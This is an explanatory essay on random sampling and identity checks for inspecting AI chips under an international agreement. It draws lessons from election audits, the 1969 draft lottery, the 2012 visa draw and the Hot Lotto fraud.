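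This only works if the operator cannot predict the generator's next number. Stark and Ottoboni note that three outputs are enough to work out the constants of a linear congruential generator, a simple type that some statistics packages still used at the time. An operator that could work out the random numbers that selected the first few chips might then predict all the others. Hashes do not have this weakness as long as the seed stays secret.

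A time limit is still useful. If the list gives the exact slot, the operator should be able to show the chip within minutes, and a team should stay at the rack until it does. Otherwise the operator could claim to be looking for the chip while someone prepares a substitute.

### What each identity check proves

A chip in the right slot may still be the wrong chip. Inspectors have several ways to compare it with the serial number they drew:

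| Check | What a match proves | How an operator could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Printed label | Somebody attached a label with this number | Print a new label |
| Number read through the server's software | The server reported this number | Alter the software |
| Factory-fused identity | A circuit returned this identity at the test pins | Build a circuit that returns a copied identity |
| Signed attestation | A device with the chip's secret key signed a new message | Extract the key, or pass the message to the real chip elsewhere |

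Labels are the weakest evidence of a serial number. Defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly used a hair dryer to tamper with them. A number shown on a screen is only slightly better if the operator controls the software that displays it. Inspectors should read the number by connecting their own computer or starting the server from their own storage device.

The factory-fused ID is much harder to change. nacicankaya explains in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that manufacturers can burn a chip ID into tiny fuses while the chip is still part of a silicon wafer. The ID typically records the production lot, the wafer and the chip's position on it. Inspectors can read it by connecting an ordinary adapter to test pins on the circuit board, without opening the chip's package.

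The chip's ID is stored in fuses, and a blown fuse cannot be restored. An operator could corrupt the ID by blowing more fuses, but to change it to a chosen one, the operator would have to open the package and rebuild the circuit with a focused ion beam. Laboratories can look for signs that somebody has opened and resealed a package. However, the ID is not secret, so a replica chip could contain a small circuit that returns a copied ID.

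The fused ID and the serial number on the operator's list may be different numbers, so inspectors need a trustworthy record that links them. In the blog post, nacicankaya says the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC almost certainly has a record of the IDs of the chips it made, though the company has not confirmed this. The post urges TSMC to publish a Merkle root of that record now, before anyone has a reason to falsify it. Inspectors could then check that an ID belonged to a real chip without trusting either the United States or China.

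In signed attestation, the inspectors send the chip a new random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it. A replica cannot copy this key from a label or a fuse. But the signature doesn't prove where the chip is, because a replica could forward the message over the network to the real chip in another building and return that chip's signature. The team should therefore disconnect the server from every network before the test. The team can also give the chip a large calculation, which a non-working dummy would fail to complete.

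Attestation has limits that only a physical examination can address. Shavit notes that many existing chips lack the security hardware that attestation requires, and that experts expect someone with unlimited physical access could defeat this hardware. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways that would be very hard to hide from an inspector, especially if the manufacturer adds packaging that shows tampering.

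### Shavit's inspection and the neutral site

In Shavit's plan, the inspector first confirms that the chip's serial number matches the one requested, which also shows that the owner has not secretly sold the chip. Next, the inspector reads the chip's saved records of its work and compares them with what the developer has reported about its training runs. Finally, the inspector checks whether anyone has tampered with the mechanism that saves the records.

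At Shavit's estimate of 1,000 chips a year per inspector, checking 150 would take one person about eight weeks, or ten people four working days. Inspectors could instead confirm the identity of all 150 during the visit and choose a smaller group for the other two steps. If they rank the chips by hash, the first 15 are a random sample. Checking 15 chips has a 96 percent chance of revealing tampering that affects 20 percent of the site's chips, but only a 26 percent chance if it affects 2 percent.

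Inspectors can examine these chips on the premises or send them to a neutral site. Shavit expects security-conscious operators may prefer to send them, so that inspectors do not have to work inside the data center. Chips usually sit in servers that are easy to remove, and the operator can take out storage devices and other sensitive parts first. Sending 15 servers with eight chips each would put 120 chips out of use, or 0.6 percent of the site's chips.

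If inspectors never enter the building, the operator can send a chip from anywhere, so its arrival doesn't prove that it came from the declared site. It is safer for inspectors to identify each chip in its rack, seal the server and travel with it. At the neutral site, both sides check the seal before anyone opens the server.

### Chips the operator cannot produce

An honest operator will sometimes be unable to show a chip. Suppose 5 percent of the 20,000 chips need repair each year and each repair takes four weeks. About 77 chips are then away at any time, and the sample has a 44 percent chance of including at least one of them.

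Inspectors must not draw another chip whenever a selected chip is missing, or the operator could excuse every absence. Ignoring even one absence in the sample would lower the chance of detection from 95 to 80 percent, and ignoring three would lower it to 35 percent.

AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board, lets financial auditors replace a selected item only if the test does not apply to it. If the test applies but the auditor cannot carry it out, even in another suitable way, the item counts as an error. Chip inspectors could likewise replace an entry that turned out to be one of the decoys an operator may put on a hidden list. A chip that the operator cannot find would count as missing.

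Election auditors treat lost ballots the same way. If the draw selects a ballot that is on the list but not in the box, they count it as the ballot that would cast the most doubt on the announced result. Bañuelos and Stark (2012) prove in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* that this keeps the risk of confirming a wrong result within the intended limit. Auditors need to make this assumption only about ballots they draw and cannot find, not about every ballot that might be missing. *MERGE* (2024), a proposal for voting at remote locations, applies the rule to paper ballots that are delayed or lost in the mail.

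Bañuelos and Stark also cover items missing from the list, as long as auditors know the largest possible total. If delivery records suggest that the site could have up to 20,100 chips, inspectors can add 100 placeholders to the list of 20,000. Any placeholder they draw counts as a missing chip unless the operator can account for the difference.

#### How much one missing chip matters

The rules of the PCAOB, the board that oversees company auditors in the United States, let auditors leave an item unexamined if treating it as an error would not change their conclusion. In a sample of 150 chips, a single absence changes the conclusion, because inspectors can then say with 95 percent confidence only that no more than about 3.1 percent of all the chips are missing, instead of 2 percent.

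If one chip in the first sample is missing without explanation, an agreement could require a second sample of 150, all of which must be in place. Two absences in the first sample, or one in the second, would lead to a check of every chip. The operator with 400 missing chips would then have a 5.5 percent chance of passing, compared with 4.8 percent under a rule that allows no absences. An honest operator that had lost a single chip would almost certainly pass.

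The second sample needs a new seed if the operator knows the first seed. Rivest's ranking and Eastlake's method can both select more items from the same seed, which is convenient for replacing committee members who decline. But an operator that knows the seed also knows which chips come next and could spend the visit preparing them.

#### Repairs, failures and sensitive work

If the draw selects a chip that the operator marked as under repair before the list closed, another team can visit the repair shop, or the operator can return the chip by a deadline so inspectors can read its fused ID. The agreement should also limit the number of marked chips. With a limit of 100, the operator could claim that 100 of its 400 missing chips were under repair, but the other 300 would still give inspectors a 90 percent chance of finding a gap.

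Failed chips are harder to identify because they may not be able to sign a message or run a calculation, so an operator could pass off a dummy as a broken chip. If the test pins still work and return the right ID, inspectors can check the package for tampering and count the chip as present. Otherwise, they should seal the chip, send it to a laboratory and leave the result open until the laboratory has identified it. Operators would also have to keep failed chips until inspectors release them, since they could otherwise claim that any missing chip had failed and been thrown away.

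Sensitive work may justify a delay but not an exemption. If a selected chip is processing military data or a customer's secrets, the operator can have a fixed amount of time to stop the work and erase the memory. During that time, inspectors watch the rack from a distance or guard the only door to the room. The operator can then bring the server out and remove its storage before the inspectors identify the chip.

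If a state insists that inspectors never touch certain chips, the agreement should put those chips on a separate list before the draw and cap their number. Shavit accepts a similar exemption for chips that would not save records of their work, and points out that any assurance would then apply only to the chips inspectors may monitor. If 2,000 of the 20,000 chips were exempt, a clean sample would support a conclusion only about the other 18,000.

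## Checking afterwards that the selection was unbiased

Once the inspectors have left, the inspected state and the other members of the agreement can recompute a draw from its transcript, or compare many draws and test statistically whether some sites come up too often. Recomputing can expose a single rigged draw. Statistical tests usually need years of data, but they also work on draws that can't be recomputed.

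### What a reviewer checks

The transcript of a site draw contains the signed rules, the root of the site list, the inspectorate's commitment, the state's number, the beacon pulse, the opened secret and the site the team visited. For a chip draw, it also contains the list positions drawn and what inspectors found for each one. Every message needs a reliable timestamp, but anyone can backdate their own file, so a neutral body should log the hash of each message as it arrives. Several members of the agreement should keep copies of the log.

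| Check | What failure looks like | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The log received the list and the inspectorate's commitment before the seed existed | One of them arrived after the pulse | The state for a late list, the inspectorate for a late commitment |
| The state published only one list | Two signed roots follow the same earlier root | The state |
| The draw used the pulse named in the rules | The result matches only if the reviewer uses a different pulse | The inspectorate |
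| The pulse is authentic | Two saved copies differ, but both have valid signatures | The beacon's operator, or a thief with its key |
| Each opened value matches its commitment | The hashes differ, or a party never opens its value | The party that made the commitment |
| Independent software selects the same site and chips | The draw selected site 12, but the team went to site 25 | The inspectorate |
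| Every slot has an opened secret and a recorded outcome | The April secret is missing, or nobody explained a cancelled trip | The inspectorate |

If the two sides made the seed for a chip draw together, each is responsible for its own commitment and opening.

A failed check shows whose message was wrong, but not whether that party cheated. For example, a list may be late because a server broke down.

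Reviewers should write their own program from the agreed rule, because rerunning the inspectorate's program would repeat any mistakes in it. If the two programs produce different selections, the cause may be the rule or ordinary sampling software, as with the two versions of R, so reviewers should find the cause before blaming anyone.

### Checking a draw without seeing the lists

The inspectorate and the state both know the sites, so they can make every check. To let other governments check the draw without seeing the list, the state can publish the list's Merkle root and the number of entries, 40. After the inspectorate reveals its secret for March, anyone can compute that the draw selected entry 25. The state then publishes the salted hash of that entry and the six hashes that link it to the root.

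Other governments now know that the state fixed entry 25 before the draw, but not which site it describes. The inspectorate has seen the name and the salt, and signs a statement that its team went to that site. Governments that do not trust this statement can ask the state to open the entry to them. That would reveal one site out of 40, and satellites may already have photographed inspectors at its gate.

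The numbering can also give information away. If the state lists its sites from north to south, outsiders learn roughly where entry 25 is. The state can safely shuffle the list instead, as long as it does so before the seed exists. It should keep the same numbering for at least a year so others can see how often each entry comes up. A public label on each entry, such as "operator A" or "operator B", would also let them compare how often inspectors visit each operator.

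The same method works for chips if the program selects positions on the list. The operator publishes the salted hashes of the 150 selected entries and their proofs, and inspectors confirm that the hashes match the serial numbers they saw. If the program instead ranks chips by hash, checking the selection requires the whole list, so a few reviewers from other states would have to run the program on a computer that stays in the building.

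### Testing many draws for bias

Suppose two operators own 20 of the 40 sites each, and inspectors visit six different sites in a year. The chance that all six belong to operator A is the number of ways to choose six of its 20 sites, divided by the number of ways to choose six of all 40:

38,760 / 3,838,380 ≈ 1 percent.

Operator A would have reason to complain, but the figure is valid only if someone named operator A before the visits. If six visits to operator B would have looked just as suspicious, the chance of six visits to either one is 2 percent. If 50 states each had two such operators, the chance of seeing this pattern in at least one state each year would be 64 percent, even if every draw were honest.

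Bias against a single site is much harder to find. If someone doubled the military laboratory's chance of selection from the honest 2.5 percent to 5 percent, a reviewer who already suspected this would need about 340 draws to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. At 12 inspections a year, that would take 28 years. Over those draws, an honest process would select the laboratory eight or nine times on average, and the reviewer would raise the alarm at 14 or more selections.

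The table gives the number of draws for this and other kinds of bias, with the same standards for alarms:

| Bias | Draws needed | Years at 12 inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| Each of operator A's sites is twice as likely to come up as each of operator B's | About 60 | 5 |
| One site, suspected in advance, comes up twice as often as it should | About 340 | 28 |
| One site that nobody suspected in advance comes up twice as often as it should | About 800 | 66 |
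| One site, suspected in advance, comes up one and a half times as often as it should | About 1,170 | 98 |

The third row takes longer than the second because the reviewer has to test all 40 sites, which requires a stricter threshold for each test to keep false alarms rare. Pooling data from many states, as the OPCW's performance reports do, helps if all the draws use the same program. But data from other states don't help detect an inspectorate that rigs one draw a year against one laboratory.

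Chip draws provide more data, since each visit produces 150 selections. If a faulty program picked chips from the first half of the list twice as often as from the second, about 100 of the 150 would come from the first half. An unbiased program would produce a split this uneven in fewer than one in 10,000 draws. A statistical test would still not detect a program that avoided only the operator's missing chips, because the sample would otherwise look normal.

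### Three draws that failed

#### The 1969 draft lottery

On 1 December 1969, the United States drew birthdays to decide the order in which it would draft young men. Officials had put each of the 366 dates in a capsule. *Randomization and Social Affairs* (Fienberg, 1971) reprints a newspaper account of how they mixed the capsules the weekend before, while a magazine editor watched. They added one month at a time to a wooden box and pushed each new batch into the earlier ones, so they mixed the January capsules this way 11 times and the December capsules only once. They then shook the box, carried it up and down three flights of stairs, and poured the capsules into a bowl without stirring them.

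In the 1970 US draft lottery, dates late in the year tended to be drawn too early. *Nonrandom Risk* (Starr, 1997) shows that the first 183 dates drawn included 74 from the first half of the year and 109 from the second. A fair draw would give about 91.5 of each. The standard chi-square test squares each gap between the actual and expected counts, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results. Across both halves of the draw, the total is 13.4, which a fair lottery would reach less than once in 2,000 times. After officials improved the mixing, the next lottery passed the same test.

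No transcript could have proved the 1969 draft lottery fair, because no published rule determined the order of the dates from a seed. Fienberg found no detailed official description of the procedure, and the officer in charge did not know which end of the box he had poured from. A requirement that outsiders be able to recompute the result would have ruled out this method before the draw. Only statistical analysis exposed the fault, after the government had announced the order.

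Officials had made a similar mistake in 1940, when they poured numbered capsules into a bowl in batches of about a hundred. None of the numbers from 300 to 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws. Officials had been more careful about the list in 1917. According to Fienberg, they published each man's serial number several days before the draw so that nobody could suspect them of assigning favorable numbers afterwards.

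#### The 2012 diversity visa draw

Each year, the US State Department draws names to decide who may apply for 50,000 visas reserved for people from countries with few recent immigrants. Almost 15 million people entered the draw for 2012, and the department published the results on 1 May 2011. Four days later, it shut down the results page because almost all the winners had applied on the first two days of the 30-day entry period. The appeals court ruling *Smirnov v. Clinton* (D.C. Circuit, 2012) explains that the new program for putting applications in random order "didn't randomize" and instead selected them in the order the computer had stored them.

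The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) found that the department had replaced commercial software that had worked for years. One contractor wrote, tested and installed the new program. The contractor's tests checked that the number of winners and each region's limit were correct, but not that the order was random. The department's independent testing team took no part.

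Recomputing the draw with independent software would have caught the fault at once. Running the program with two different seeds would have been a simpler way to catch it, because the same people would have won both times. Statistics were also enough in this case, since 98 percent of the winners had applied in the first two days. If applications had arrived evenly, that share would have been about 7 percent.

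#### The Hot Lotto fraud

Eddie Tipton was the security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which built random number generators for several US state lotteries. *State of Wisconsin v. Eddie R. Tipton* (2016), a criminal complaint from the Wisconsin Department of Justice, describes what analysts found in three of these machines. One program file differed from the version the association would have submitted for outside testing. On three days of the year, if the draw took place after 8 p.m. on a Wednesday or Saturday, this file made the winning numbers predictable by computing them from facts such as the machine's name and how many numbers were drawn.

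Of roughly 300 Wisconsin draws between December 2007 and December 2010, four met these conditions. When the analysts recreated those four draws on the original machines, they got exactly the winning numbers. One set had won a $2 million jackpot for Tipton's friend Robert Rhodes.

The scheme was exposed by a 2010 ticket for another game, Hot Lotto, whose $16.5 million jackpot the lottery never paid. The Associated Press article *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long* (2017) reports that Iowa's supreme court overturned Tipton's first conviction because of the delay. By then he had agreed to plead guilty to a broader charge, and according to The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, he received a sentence of up to 25 years.

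Statistical tests would not have found this fraud, because the winning numbers looked ordinary and the machines worked properly on nearly all other days. Checking the source of the seed would have stopped it, because the machine generated its own seed on the rigged dates. If officials had thrown dice in public and several people had computed the winning numbers from the result, Tipton's file would have produced different numbers from everyone else's programs.

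Rhodes told investigators that Tipton said the altered file had the same size and checksum as the original. A checksum is a short value meant to detect accidental errors, and a programmer can often construct a second file that matches it. Constructing a second file that matches a SHA-256 hash is infeasible, so the rules for a draw should identify the program by its full SHA-256 hash.

### Colorado's publicly seeded audits

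In every statewide election since 2017, Colorado has selected ballots to audit using a draw that outsiders can recompute. According to Verified Voting's *Audit Laws*, a summary of state rules, the state chooses which contests to audit by the Friday after the election. On the 13th day after the election, it generates the seed for the draw in a public meeting and uses it to select the ballots.

For its 2025 audit, the Colorado Secretary of State published the counties' ballot lists, hashes of the files the counties uploaded, and a video of the meeting. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2024 General Election* (2024) lists all twenty dice rolls that make up the 2024 seed, 53417960661093690826. It also gives the version of the selection software, 3.0.1, and links to the code. Anyone with these files can run the program and check whether it selects the same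 ballots, but this protects voters only if somebody does it.

The practice was still in use in late 2026. Boulder County's *Official Results for 2026 Statewide Primary Election Posted following successful Risk-Limiting Audit* (2026) reports that the county checked 289 ballots that summer and found no discrepancies. Colorado completed another audit after the November election and certified the results on 27 November, according to KUNC's *Colorado certifies November election results; nearly 2.74 million ballots cast* (2026). Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026) reports that Texas threw dice on a livestream the same month for its first statewide audit of this kind.

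Colorado's method would suit a draw of chips inside a data center, but a site draw would also need the inspectorate's secret.

### Resolving a dispute

The IETF ran a flawed draw in 2006. The chair of the nominating committee had published the list of volunteers late, and the list included someone who was not eligible. The draw did not select that person, and the chair called the harm "minimal" in the announcement quoted in *NomCom 2006/07* (2006). The chair still discarded the result and drew again with new random numbers.

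*Adjusting the Nomcom process* (2006), a discussion on the IETF's mailing list, explains why this was awkward. Because the list was late, people could suspect that someone had added the name after seeing the random numbers. Deleting the name would have let the organizer choose between two results, and a new draw gave the organizer a second chance. Others replied that Eastlake's rule already covered this case, since it says to leave the name on the list and skip it if it comes up. The next year, the list of volunteers appeared a week before the draw with the note "The numbering is final," according to the IETF's *Nomcom 2007-8* (2007).

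An AI agreement should likewise settle the procedure before anyone knows which result a decision would favor. Eastlake suggests giving people about a week to repeat the calculation, and a later draft requires a deadline for complaints. Each complaint should name the check that failed. A panel of one expert from each side and one neutral expert could repeat that check, usually within minutes. The panel would need witnesses or documents only for facts outside the transcript, such as whether a storm grounded the team's flight.

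Neither side should be able to block the outcome by refusing to sign it. When Boulder County certified its 2026 primary, one of the three board members declined to sign because they objected to statewide election policies, but the other two certified the result anyway.

A draw should be void if a fault could have let someone choose the result, even if there is no evidence that anyone did. This covers four cases:

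1. The list or a commitment arrived after someone could have known the seed.
2. The seed came from a source other than the one in the rules.
3. A party refused to open its part of the seed, or opened a value that did not match its commitment.
4. Inspectors went to a site or checked chips that the rule did not select.

If the transcript passes every check, an unlikely pattern of visits should only prompt a closer look, not void the draw, since such patterns will occur somewhere by chance. In the visa case, complaints about the pattern led the State Department to examine the program, and the court upheld the decision to void the draw because the program had not followed the regulations.

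The party at fault must not gain a second chance. If the state's list is late, the inspectorate should use the previous list, which keeps the draw valid. If the state spoils a chip draw, inspectors should check every chip at the site. If the inspectorate spoils a draw, a team from another member of the agreement should run the replacement, so that the inspectorate cannot keep a visit it wanted or avoid one it didn't. If both sides misread the rules, they should draw again with a later pulse already named in the agreement.

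If inspectors found 20 chips missing, the operator still has to explain where they are after the draw is voided, because the chips are missing however they were selected. But if the inspectors checked 150 chips and found them all, voiding the draw means they can no longer claim 95 percent confidence that fewer than 2 percent are missing. The operator then loses its clean result, just as the winners of the first visa draw lost their places.
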